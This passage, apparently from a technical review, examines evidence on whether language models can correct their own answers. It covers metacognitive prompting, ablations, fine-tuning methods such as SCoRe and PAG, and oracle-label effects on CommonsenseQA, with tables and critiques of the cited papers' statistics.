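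Hou and colleagues come closer to the missing ablation with their own system, MetaCrit. It calls the model four times, to draft an answer, assess whether the draft is valid, criticise it and combine everything into a final answer. Using GPT-3.5, they removed the assessment and the criticism in turn.

| Task | Full system | Without the assessment | Without the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 87.4% | 84.4% | 86.1% |
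| MMLU | 75.3% | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| BBQ | 82.9% | 75.3% | 74.9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 82.1% | 79.3% | 79.1% |

Accuracy fell in all eight cases, but only the drops on BBQ were large. On CREAK, which had 230 items, removing the assessment led to seven fewer right answers, and removing the criticism led to three fewer. Hou and colleagues write that removing the criticism improved accuracy on CrowS-Pairs, but in their table it fell. Removing a call also reduces computation, so part of each drop may be unrelated to reviewing. These results give the critical-evaluation stage only indirect support, because that stage is one of five instructions in a single prompt, not a separate call that reads a finished draft.

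### Overthinking and overcorrection

Wang and Zhao inspected wrong answers by hand and sorted the errors specific to their prompt into two kinds. In the published version of the paper, 68.3% were overthinking, where the model overcomplicates a simple item, and 31.7% were overcorrection, where the model strays too far from an accurate first reading when it reviews its answer. In the first version, they found overthinking mainly in easy tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and overcorrection mainly in WiC and WSC.

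The two printed examples are both from WiC and are hard to tell apart. The first compares "excite" in "Excite the neurons" and in a sentence about fireworks that excited the people present. The model correctly judged the meanings different, but on review it decided that both involve triggering a reaction and changed its answer to "same", with 90% confidence. The second compares the "easiness" of a deed with the "easiness" of the feeling between two people. The model again began with "different", then decided on review that both uses concern emotional states and switched to "same", with 85% confidence. Wang and Zhao call the first error overthinking and the second overcorrection, but in both the model looked for something the two uses had in common and found an abstract similarity.

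These examples show that the review sometimes makes right answers wrong, but the percentages don't measure how often. They add up to 100, so they only divide errors between these two kinds and exclude items that the model got wrong at first and left wrong. The 31.7% figure can't be converted into the share of right answers that the review made wrong without knowing how many answers were right at the preliminary stage.

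The prompt has the model reassess only when it is unsure, so it also matters whether the model is unsure about the answers it gets wrong. In the first version, Wang and Zhao counted a stated confidence above 75% as high. Averaged over all models and datasets, they reported that 58.3% of answers were right with high confidence, 8.7% right with low confidence, 5.9% wrong with high confidence and 27.1% wrong with low confidence. On these figures, the models were rarely confident and wrong, but only 67.0% of their answers were right. The accuracy table in the same paper averages about 90% over the nine classification tasks and is never below 79% on any of them. The tenth dataset, which rates the similarity between sentences, could not explain the difference even if every answer to it counted as wrong. One set of figures must be mistaken or measure something else, and until this is resolved, the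 confidence results are poor evidence that the models were unsure when they were wrong.

### Whether these are the wrong benchmarks

In *Think2*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (February 2026) call it a "fundamental category error" to evaluate metacognition on GLUE, SuperGLUE and similar benchmarks. In their account, metacognition means monitoring and regulating a process of thought, and simple classification leaves little to regulate because it needs only a quick, intuitive response. They argue that a task that does not naturally lead to detailed reasoning cannot be a valid test of self-correction. Higher scores on such tasks may come from longer replies rather than from an ability to regulate reasoning.

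They base the claim that the tasks are shallow on *From Remembering to Metacognition* by Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025). That paper sorts popular benchmarks by Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from educational psychology that runs from remembering and understanding up to evaluating and creating. Most of the datasets fell at the lower end. More broadly, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in their July survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, consider it still unclear when and how far language models can show effective metacognition.

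Elenjical and colleagues propose a prompt with phases for planning, monitoring and evaluation, based on the work of the psychologist Ann Brown. They compared it with a plain prompt, chain of thought and metacognitive prompting on Llama 3 and on Qwen3 with its built-in reasoning switched on. Both models have about eight billion parameters. The tests covered mathematics, programming, factual questions and a task they call CorrectBench, in which the model sees a question with its previous answer and must review that answer.

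| Task and model | Plain | Chain of thought | Metacognitive prompt | Brown prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic), Llama 3 | 80.7% | 78.0% | 74.3% | 69.6% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 | 91.7% | 90.9% | 88.4% | 91.7% |
| CorrectBench, Llama 3 | 52.9% | 75.0% | 74.9% | 68.1% |
| CorrectBench, Qwen3 | 79.0% | 82.2% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

These results give the objection little support. On CorrectBench, the task closest to self-correction, metacognitive prompting equalled the Brown prompt with Qwen3 and beat it by nearly seven points with Llama 3. It beat chain of thought by 0.4 points with Qwen3 and was slightly behind it with Llama 3. The table gives accuracy only after the review, so readers can compare the prompts but can't tell whether any of them improved on the previous answers.

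The arithmetic results don't fairly test Wang and Zhao's method, because Elenjical and colleagues rewrote its prompt. In their version, the model re-evaluates its assumptions before it computes a solution, so it has no preliminary answer to review.

Their best-known figure, a threefold increase in successful self-correction, comes from a separate study in which volunteers judged Qwen3's reasoning on CorrectBench and arithmetic. With the Brown prompt, the model improved its answer in 12 of the 24 cases where it first made an error, compared with 7 of 43 for the other prompts combined. That difference is probably not due to chance, but the other prompts did not include metacognitive prompting. The difference from chain of thought alone (3 of 12) could easily be due to chance.

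The objection is partly right. A higher score on WiC is not evidence that a model has anything like human metacognition, and accuracy figures cannot justify the method's name. But items with known labels are a natural way to test whether a review step makes labels more accurate, and this test doesn't need volunteers to judge the reasoning. Some of the tasks also give the model something to review. On the "excite" and "easiness" items, a model gave reasons, reconsidered them and changed its answer, though for the worse. CorrectBench is itself a multiple-choice test. Its prompts list options for the model to choose from by letter, and its cited source is CommonsenseQA.

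The worry about longer replies is more serious, and changing the benchmark does not remove it, since it applies equally to mathematics and programming. Only a prompt that asks for as much writing without the review can rule it out, and Elenjical and colleagues did not test one either.

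## Models trained to correct themselves, with the correction switched on and off

An experimenter can score the same system with a trained correction component on and off, which ought to allow the comparison that metacognitive prompting lacks. RTE, WSC and WiC would suit this test, but no one seems to have published full results for any of them, with per-task differences, test-set sizes and the number of training runs. Such results may still be in the appendix of a paper on another topic. WSC would be hard to train on anyway. Wang and colleagues think BERT did badly on it partly because the dataset is so small.

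The closest evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, labelling parts of sentences, questions about images, and mathematics. It involves three accuracies: the base model's before training, the trained model's on its first answer, and the trained model's on its corrected answer. Only the difference between the last two measures the effect of the correction step.

### Small models that check their own answers

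In *Small Language Model Can Self-Correct*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six open models of 6 to 13 billion parameters to answer a question, check the answer and revise it if necessary, all in one reply. To build the training data, they had a model answer each multiple-choice question several times with a chain of thought, and used a program to compare the chosen option with the answer key. They followed each right answer with a statement that it was correct, and each wrong one with an admission of error, a new explanation and the right option. GPT-3.5 wrote the new explanations after being given the right option. This produced about 15,000 examples from OpenBookQA (school science, four options) and CommonsenseQA (five options).

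The matching was rather crude. In an example printed as a right answer, the model chooses "D. amusement park", although D is "fairgrounds" and "amusement park" is E.

Fine-tuning makes the training text more probable by reducing a quantity called the loss, which normally counts every word of the reply. When a reply begins with a mistake, this also trains the model to make the mistake. Partial answer masking leaves the words of the wrong answer out of the count:

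loss = −Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | question, earlier words of the reply)

Here *y*ₜ is the word at position *t*, and *m*ₜ is 0 inside a wrong answer and 1 everywhere else. The wrong answer is still in the model's input, so the model learns to follow a wrong answer with an admission and a correction, but it is no longer trained to write wrong answers itself.

Han and colleagues tested the models on 500 OpenBookQA and 1,200 CommonsenseQA questions. Three of the six, Llama2-7B and the two Vicuna models, rarely revised their answers. They marked at least 97% of their first answers as correct, and correction changed their accuracy by less than a percentage point. The table shows results for the other three models. Where two of the paper's tables disagree, the table here uses the score that matches the paper's counts of changed answers.

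| Model and test | First answer | Corrected answer | Fixed | Broken | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuteGPT-7B, OpenBookQA | 25.2% | 29.0% | 39 | 20 | 10% | 16% |
| CuteGPT-13B, OpenBookQA | 37.2% | 42.0% | 78 | 54 | 25% | 29% |
| ChatGLM-6B, OpenBookQA | 37.0% | 42.6% | 59 | 31 | 19% | 17% |
| CuteGPT-7B, CommonsenseQA | 23.2% | 26.9% | 51 | 6 | 6% | 2% |
| CuteGPT-13B, CommonsenseQA | 35.6% | 37.9% | 159 | 131 | 21% | 31% |
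| ChatGLM-6B, CommonsenseQA | 34.3% | 38.7% | 146 | 92 | 19% | 22% |

All of these gains except the fifth are statistically significant by McNemar's test, but they depend heavily on how poor the first answers were. In four of the six rows the break rate is higher than the fix rate, and accuracy rises only because so many first answers were wrong. A model that started at 70% accuracy and had CuteGPT-13B's fix and break rates on CommonsenseQA would lose about 15 points.

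The models were weak at checking their answers. On OpenBookQA, ChatGLM-6B judged 43% of its wrong answers to be wrong, but also 35% of its right ones. The models changed some right answers to wrong ones, so they can't have revised only after a real error, as one sentence in the paper suggests. That would have required an answer key.

Han and colleagues do not report how accurate the models were before fine-tuning. We therefore can't tell whether the base model of CuteGPT-7B did any better on OpenBookQA, where the model's first answers after fine-tuning are no better than guessing.

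Han and colleagues also trained the models without masking, and the results show that the correction gain can be misleading by itself. Without masking, correction raised CuteGPT-13B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 13.7 points, from 20.5% to 34.2%. With masking, the gain was only 2.3 points, but final accuracy was higher, at 37.9%. The unmasked model had learned to give a wrong answer first and then reject it. Its first answers were about as accurate as guessing, and it rejected 98% of them. Across five models and two tests, masking gave the higher final accuracy in nine of ten cases. Han and colleagues write that correction helped most with masking, but the largest correction gains in their table come from models trained without it.

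### Separate correction stages in labelling and image questions

Semantic role labelling marks who did what to whom in a sentence. In "That country recently bought 200,000 tons of sugar", a system must find the verb "bought" and label the country as the buyer and the sugar as the thing bought. In *LLMs Can Also Do Well!*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of seven and eight billion parameters to find the verbs first and then label the phrases around them. After each step, the model checks its output for errors and rewrites it, up to three times. A retrieval component supplies dictionary-like descriptions of each verb.

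The researchers removed the components one at a time and tested each version on two Chinese test sets. The scores are F1, which combines the share of the system's labels that are correct with the share of the true labels that it finds.

| System | CPB1.0 (983 sentences) | CoNLL-2009 (2,556 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.31 | 86.78 |
| Without self-correction | 87.05 | 85.47 |
| Without role descriptions | 86.43 | 84.02 |
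| Without retrieval | 85.92 | 82.86 |

The paper's caption describes the second test set as English, but the full system's score on it is the same one the paper reports for Chinese. Each score is the median of three training runs. The test sentences contain about 8,000 and 28,000 labelled relations, so the losses of 1.26 and 1.31 points are unlikely to come from the choice of test items, but the medians don't show how much the runs varied.

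Self-correction contributed the least of the three components. Li and colleagues explain that it matters less as the model adapts to the task with more training, especially on simple sentences. This is plausible, but the ablation doesn't test it because it compares only finished systems. Correction also has its own term in the training loss, so part of the difference may come from that term's effect on the first answers. Several of the corrections shown in the paper repair the format, such as a missing verb or an unclosed tag, and a yes/no answer has little of that kind to repair. Accuracy peaked after one or two rounds of correction, depending on the dataset, and then fell.

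*RIV* (Li, Qiao and Ma, 2025) reports a cleaner ablation on a model that answers questions about images. It is a masked-diffusion model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Ordinarily, it cannot change a word once it has filled the blank. RIV adds an introspection stage, a small network that estimates how likely each word is to be wrong. The system blanks out words whose estimates exceed a threshold, and the main model refills them. The researchers froze the main model while they trained this network, so the first answers come from the same model whether the stage is on or off.

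Switching the correction stage on left scores unchanged on four of twelve benchmarks and raised them by 0.1 to 1.9 points on the other eight. The largest gain was on visual mathematics problems, from 34.3% to 36.2%. The four unchanged benchmarks include MMBench, which is multiple choice, and MME, which has yes/no questions. Li, Qiao and Ma suggest that the model answers such questions directly, which leaves little to refine. If so, the same would apply to most of SuperGLUE.

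They also trained the main model and the error detector together. On another set of visual mathematics problems, that system scored 56.7% without correction and 57.0% with it, so correction seems to help slightly. But the model they started from had scored 58.1%, which means the joint training lowered the score by more than correction raised it.

### Why supervised training leaves answers alone

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate finished examples of revision. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of it on Gemini 1.5 Flash before they developed SCoRe. The model attempted 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark, then reviewed each solution after a prompt stating that it might contain an error. In the table, "pairs" means training on a wrong answer followed by an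 unrelated right one, and "own successes" means training on the model's own successful revisions.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 23 | 79 |
| Own successes | 55.4% | 41.2% | 27 | 98 |
| Own successes, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 13 | 11 |
| Pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 27 | 18 |
| Pairs, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0 |
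| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 29 | 7 |

When every training example ended in a successful change, the model kept changing right answers. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed the same stopped this, but it also suppressed useful corrections. In the fifth row, the model never turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Kumar and colleagues measured how much the two replies differed in wording and found that the fine-tuned models often made no edits. Copying the first answer is easy to learn by imitation because it is always correct when that answer is right, while recognising a wrong answer is much harder.

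A second difficulty is that the training examples contain the mistakes of the model that produced them, and the model's mistakes change as it is trained. In one experiment, the fine-tuned model became better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its new ones. Similarly, in the image system, a detector trained on randomly replaced words brought no improvement, while one trained on the model's real errors added 0.9 points.

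Reinforcement learning deals with the second difficulty, because the model trains on answers it has just written and is rewarded when the result is right. It does not automatically deal with the first, because a model can earn the full reward by improving its first answers and repeating them. Kumar and colleagues saw this in ordinary two-turn training, where both answers improved but the gap between them did not widen.

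### How SCoRe rewards a change of answer

SCoRe trains a model in two stages. The first stage rewards the model only for its second answer, and penalises it if its first answers drift away from those of the base model. The model cannot raise its reward by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to revise.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second answer earns

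*r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

with α a positive constant. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, set α to 10 when they rebuilt the method. A fix then earns 11, a right answer kept earns 1, a wrong answer left wrong earns nothing, and a break costs 10. Without the first stage, the gain between turns on MATH was 2.2 points instead of 4.4, and without the bonus it was 2.6.

SCoRe corrected 29 wrong answers and made 7 right answers wrong, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Most of the change from the base model comes from making fewer right answers wrong. The share of wrong answers corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%, and the share of right answers made wrong fell from 30% to about 2%. The abstract's figure of 15.6% is the difference between SCoRe's gain of 4.4 points and the base model's loss of 11.2, so most of it comes from avoiding that loss.

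Someone using the base model would not ask for a review, and would get 52.6%. SCoRe's corrected answers score 64.4%, which is 11.8 points higher, but its first answers were already 7.4 points higher. Kumar and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model on single answers only, and it scored 61.8% with one call. SCoRe needs two calls to get 2.6 points more, a difference of 13 problems out of 500. If exactly one of the two models was right on a tenth of the problems, that difference would just miss statistical significance.

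On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, SCoRe's whole gain came from correction. Its first answers were slightly worse than the base model's (52.4% against 53.7%), but its second answers reached 64.6%, with 25 programs fixed and 5 broken. In a compute-matched test of SCoRe on MATH, a majority vote over 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 solutions, correcting each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. Correction may help on these tasks because a revised proof or program, unlike a label, can reuse the sound parts of the first attempt.

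### Successors for small models

In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) train a model to check its own answer and revise it only if the check finds it wrong. The training rewards correct answers and correct verdicts separately. They also rebuilt SCoRe for comparison and tested all the systems on the same 500 mathematics problems, averaging over 32 samples.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, first | Qwen2.5-1.5B, final | Change in points | Llama3-8B, first | Llama3-8B, final | Change in points |
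|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 52.4% | −0.8 | 28.7% | 26.6% | −2.1 |
| Single answers | 61.6% | 62.4% | +0.8 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 0.0 |
| Two turns, no safeguards | 62.1% | 64.0% | +1.9 | 33.3% | 35.4% | +2.1 |
| SCoRe | 61.9% | 63.9% | +2.0 | 32.0% | 35.2% | +3.2 |
| PAG | 62.2% | 65.2% | +3.0 | 35.1% | 36.7% | +1.6 |

Correction adds between 1.6 and 3.2 points in the last three rows, less than SCoRe's original gain of 4.4 points. Plain two-turn training reached about the same final score as SCoRe's two-stage training, even though its answers stopped changing sooner.

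Small models have other problems with this kind of training. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) found that SCoRe's penalty on first answers made training collapse unless the model had first learned some correction by supervised fine-tuning. Successful revisions can also be too rare to learn from, so *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) constructs extra examples. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), reinforcement learning failed to teach self-correction in Korean to models that could not already reason well in the language.

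Training a model on corrections may improve its first answers rather than its ability to correct them. In *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned two models with fewer than four billion parameters on their own successful corrections, and tested them on 500 factual questions. Before training, 29.4% of Phi3-mini's first answers were right. In the best version of the training, first answers reached 39.2% and corrected answers 39.4%, a difference of only 0.2 points. Both of these scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best from up to ten rounds, chosen using the test questions. With the smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the best corrected score was never higher than the best first-answer score.

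*ReflectEvo* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains, including a rise from 38.2% to 71.2% for Llama-3-8B on a selection of reasoning tasks from BIG-bench. But the model revises only the answers that an answer key marks wrong, so accuracy cannot fall. Under the same rule, the untrained model reached 52.4% when it simply tried again. Fine-tuning on plain questions and answers, with no reflection, gave 61.6% on the first attempt and needed no answer key at test time.

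The best recent evidence on multiple-choice tests comes from Abbasloo and Cheng. In their method, the model answers, makes the strongest objection it can to its answer, decides whether the objection is valid, and answers again. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and correct decisions about the objection, and penalises abandoning a correct answer or rejecting a valid objection. The aim is similar to that of fine-tuning a model not to switch answers when a user challenges it, except that here the model challenges itself. The table gives accuracy before and after the challenge, averaged over three training runs for the trained models. MMLU-Redux is a cleaned-up set of exam questions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

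| Training | Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Redux | Qwen3-8B, GPQA | Gemma-2 9B, MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% → 74.7% | 42.1% → 38.0% | 50.6% → 37.7% |
| Single answers | 82.2% → 75.0% | 41.6% → 38.4% | 73.5% → 40.3% |
| SCoRe | 82.7% → 78.1% | 42.8% → 41.5% | 68.5% → 61.2% |
| Self-disagreement | 82.5% → 82.4% | 43.9% → 44.4% | 73.5% → 74.1% |

This test is fair to the self-disagreement method, which trained the model on the same exchange, but not to SCoRe's correction step, because SCoRe trains with a plain request to look for errors and no written counter-argument. Self-disagreement training removed nearly all of the accuracy loss that the challenge causes in the other models, but the model still found few errors when challenged. Over nine benchmarks, the second answer was better than the first by 0.3 points with Qwen3-8B and 0.9 with Gemma-2 9B. On MMLU-Redux with Qwen3-8B, a user could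 skip the two replies after the first answer without losing accuracy.

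## CommonSenseQA with and without the answer key

When a model has no special training in self-correction, a review prompt can greatly raise or lower its measured accuracy, depending on whether the experimenter uses the answer key. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* tested GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge. The model's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the true answers determined which questions it reviewed, but fell from 75.8% to 38.1% when it reviewed every answer.

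The review prompt came from Kim, Baldi and McAleer, who had reported a gain of about 15 points on this benchmark. The model first answers the question and explains its reasoning. It is then told to review its answer and find problems with it, and finally to improve the answer based on those problems. A second round repeats the last two steps, so one round takes three calls to the model and two rounds take five.

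Huang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on all 1,221 development questions and GPT-4 on a random sample of 200 to reduce cost, both at a temperature of 1. They chose the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 because an earlier version almost always labeled its first answer correct.

| Model | First answer | With labels, up to two rounds | Without labels, one round | Without labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
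| GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

### What the answer key contributes

With oracle labels, only wrong answers go back for review, so the break rate is zero and accuracy cannot fall. Huang and colleagues replaced the review with random guessing to show how little skill a gain requires under this rule. Once a wrong answer is ruled out, a guesser picks one of the four remaining options and is right a quarter of the time. If that guess is also wrong, three options remain. Two rounds therefore fix 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2 of all errors, and four rounds fix every one. Two rounds of guessing raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% and GPT-4's from 82.0% to 91.0%.

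GPT-3.5 did slightly better than guessing, fixing about 57% of its errors. GPT-4 did much worse, fixing 7 of its 36 errors, while guessing would fix 18 on average. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because a guesser never repeats an option that the key has ruled out, while a model can keep its first answer. Even so, GPT-4's gain of 3.5 points is weak evidence of self-correction, because guessing would have gained 9.

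An answer key can reasonably stand in for a check that a working system would have, such as running a program against tests, but commonsense questions have no such check.

Labels may also explain the large gains from self-correction that *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports. The benchmark has 1,250 questions, some of them multiple choice, that test whether a model can apply newly invented rules. Ma, Du and colleagues had 16 models correct their answers over up to five rounds, and accuracy rose for every model, by 10.36% on average. A rise in every model is what one would expect if the models reviewed only their wrong answers, but the main text does not state whether they did. It gives a "correction rate" for each category of question but no count of right answers that became wrong. The gain could also be genuine, because the models were right on only about 44% of the questions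 at first, and at that level reviewing every answer raises accuracy if the fix rate is more than about four-fifths of the break rate. Without knowing which answers were reviewed, we can't treat the gain as good evidence that models can find their own errors.

### Reviewing every answer

Without labels, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 37.7 points in one round. It must have changed about half of its right answers to wrong ones, or more if it also fixed some errors. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the wrong options in CommonsenseQA often have some connection to the question. A model just told to find problems can easily make a case for one of them. Arithmetic problems have no such list of alternatives, and on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points in the first round of the same procedure.

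The result for GPT-4 on CommonsenseQA is much weaker evidence of harm. The drop from 82.0% to 79.5% is five questions out of 200. If the model changed five right answers to wrong ones and corrected none, the p-value would be 0.06. It would be higher if the model also corrected some answers and made the same number of additional errors. GPT-4's losses on arithmetic are more convincing because they grew from eight questions out of 200 after one round to a total of 13 after two.

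Huang and colleagues also offer a general explanation for these losses. If the first prompt is well designed, the first answer should already be the best the model can give to that prompt. Asking the model to find problems adds no information about the question but changes the text the model responds to, which can make its answer worse.

They tried other feedback prompts on GSM8K, and report that the results varied little and that none improved accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the wording can matter much more. Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, tried five review prompts on 1,273 questions from a US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 63.7% with a prompt to reflect critically on its answer, but fell to 52.5% with a prompt to check whether the answer was wrong.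 The prompt that helped GPT-4o-mini lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 55.6% to 43.4%.

With a spread this wide, one can usually find a prompt that raises the score. Huang and colleagues accept this but do not count it as intrinsic self-correction, because finding the prompt relies on labelled examples or human judgement. The same effort could go into improving the first prompt, which would require no extra model calls.

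### Majority votes and better first prompts

Two further objections apply even when a review raises accuracy. One is that the extra calls might have helped more if used differently. Huang and colleagues tested this on multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They used three copies of GPT-3.5 and the prompts of Du and colleagues, who invented the method, but tested it on the whole GSM8K test set instead of the original study's 100 problems. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

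| Responses per problem | Self-consistency | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

With nine responses each, majority voting beat debate by 5.2 points, or about 69 problems, which is far too many to be due to chance. Increasing the number of responses from six to nine raised the accuracy of voting by 2.9 points but did not improve debate. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate improves on a single answer because it draws on several samples, and that the criticism contributes little.

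This tests debate on arithmetic, so it does not show that voting beats a model's review of its own answer on a task with fixed labels. On CommonsenseQA, the three-step review did worse than a single call, so no comparison with voting was needed.

The remaining objection is that a weak first prompt can make self-correction appear to help. Huang and colleagues give the example of CommonGen-Hard, a task in which the model must write a coherent text containing 20 to 30 given concepts and is scored on the percentage it includes. Madaan and colleagues had reported that their method, Self-Refine, raised coverage from 44.0% to 67.0% by having the model identify the missing concepts and add them. But their first prompt did not explicitly require every concept. When Huang and colleagues wrote one that did, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% in a single call. With the original prompts, Self-Refine raised the same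 model's coverage from 53.0% to 61.1% and took seven calls. Applying Self-Refine to the better first drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in arithmetic. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 37.3% of the GSM8K problems when it answered without reasoning, and 88.1% after a prompt to reflect critically. But with chain of thought in the first prompt, it solved 93.1% without any review. The review had mostly let the model do the reasoning that the first prompt had left out.

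On the medical questions, too, all three of their models were most accurate with chain of thought and no review. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the best results came after a review, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Their explanation is that the models could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, the share of wrong answers that changed correlated strongly with the share of right answers that changed, across prompts and models.

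### When correction works, according to the 2024 survey

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* puts these objections in order by separating three questions that earlier papers had often run together:

1. Can a model improve its best possible first answers using only its own abilities?
2. Can it improve them with the help of external information?
3. Is the final result better than that of other methods?

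Experiments on either of the first two questions must start from the best first answers the model can give, but only need to compare those with the revised answers. Experiments on the third need strong baselines, such as self-consistency, but the first answers can be poor because only the final result matters. Experiments that use oracle labels cannot answer any of the three questions.

"Best possible" includes access to information. If a system consults a search engine only during the review, a gain may just show that searching helps, since the model could have searched before it answered. Kamoi and colleagues call this design unfair, but they consider it fair to use a code interpreter only during the review, because there is nothing to run until the model has written a program.

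Their survey covers work published up to May 2024. On the first question, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone makes self-correction work on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to it, such as questions that call for a list of answers, where the model can check each item separately. On the second, they concluded that self-correction works when reliable external feedback is available, and that fine-tuning makes it possible when there is a lot of training data. They found little work on fine-tuning with small amounts of data. On the third, they could not reach a conclusion because so few studies had compared self-correction with strong baselines.

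A CommonsenseQA item meets none of these conditions when the model has only a prompt. Its answer is a single letter, which can't be split into parts that are easier to check, and there is nothing to run or measure. The same is true of RTE, WiC and most other classification tasks. Fine-tuning is the only condition a developer can easily supply.

### The reply from neutral prompts and zero temperature

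Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that two faults in the experiments caused the negative results. An instruction to "find problems" suggests to the model that its answer is wrong. A temperature of 1 also adds randomness to the review, so a model may reject an answer it would usually accept.

They compared three review prompts at a temperature of zero. The first was the "find problems" prompt. The second asked whether the answer was correct and, if not, where the reasoning had gone wrong. The third, which they call unbiased, asked the model to verify whether the response was the most appropriate answer, justify its verdict, and then answer the original question again. All three followed the same initial prompt, taken from Huang and colleagues, which asked for an explanation with the answer.

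The table shows results on CommonsenseQA and two MMLU subjects, formal logic and conceptual physics. The last column shows the gain from the unbiased prompt as a number of questions, out of 1,221 for CommonsenseQA and 361 for MMLU.

| Task and model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Is it correct?" | Unbiased prompt | Gain in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 66.3% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 1 |
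| CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 | 84.1% | 73.6% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 6 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 62.7% | 73.3% | 75.3% | 1 |
| CommonsenseQA, Mistral 7B | 66.0% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 8 |
| MMLU, GPT-3.5 | 60.9% | 59.6% | 61.8% | 62.3% | 5 |
| MMLU, GPT-4 | 83.7% | 79.0% | 83.9% | 84.8% | 4 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8% | 61.3% | 64.5% | 67.3% | 2 |
| MMLU, Mistral 7B | 44.0% | 48.5% | 45.2% | 44.9% | 3 |

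These results strongly support the complaint about wording. With the "find problems" prompt, GPT-3.5 corrected 32 of its wrong CommonsenseQA answers but changed 149 right ones to wrong. With the unbiased prompt, it corrected 12 and made 11 wrong. The "find problems" results therefore don't show that a review must do serious damage, because that prompt was unusually harmful.

The evidence that models can correct themselves is much weaker. Accuracy rose in all eight rows, but the combined gain is 30 questions out of 6,328, or just under half a percentage point. The unbiased prompt avoids harm mainly because the model seldom changes its answer. GPT-3.5 changed 40 of its 1,221 answers with this prompt and 224 with "find problems", including changes from one wrong option to another. Liu and colleagues do not report choosing the prompt on separate questions, so some of the gain may come from picking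 a prompt that happened to do well on these ones.

They report that the average gain over six datasets is statistically significant for each of the four models. For GPT-3.5, this average depends heavily on two small datasets. Of the model's 38 additional right answers, 16 came from 100 HotpotQA questions, which have free-form answers, and 11 came from 197 yes/no questions about sports. Accuracy on the sports questions rose from 83.3% to 88.8%, the largest gain on any of their fixed-answer tasks.

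Temperature mattered less than the wording of the prompt. With the unbiased prompt on CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 gained 0.1 points from review at a temperature of 0 and lost 1.9 at a temperature of 1. With "find problems", it lost 7.6 and 8.8 points at the same two temperatures. These losses are all far smaller than the 37.7 points lost in the original experiment, even with the same style of prompt and the same temperature. Liu and colleagues list a later version of GPT-3.5 among their models, which may explain the difference. Or many of the revised replies in the original run may not have given a single letter as the answer. Either way, the original fall to 38.1% is not typical of what happens when a model reviews its answer, even with a bad prompt.

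GPT-4 gained from reviewing its answers at zero temperature because its first answers were unusually poor, not because of the temperature of the review. On the first 200 CommonsenseQA questions, it fixed seven answers and broke none, which raised its score from 81.0% to 84.5%. At five higher temperatures, from 0.3 to 1.2, its first answers to the same questions scored between 84.5% and 86.5%, and review changed the score by half a point at most. When Liu and colleagues kept the poor first answers and raised the temperature only for the review, the gain was still between 3 and 4.5 points in every test up to 1.2.

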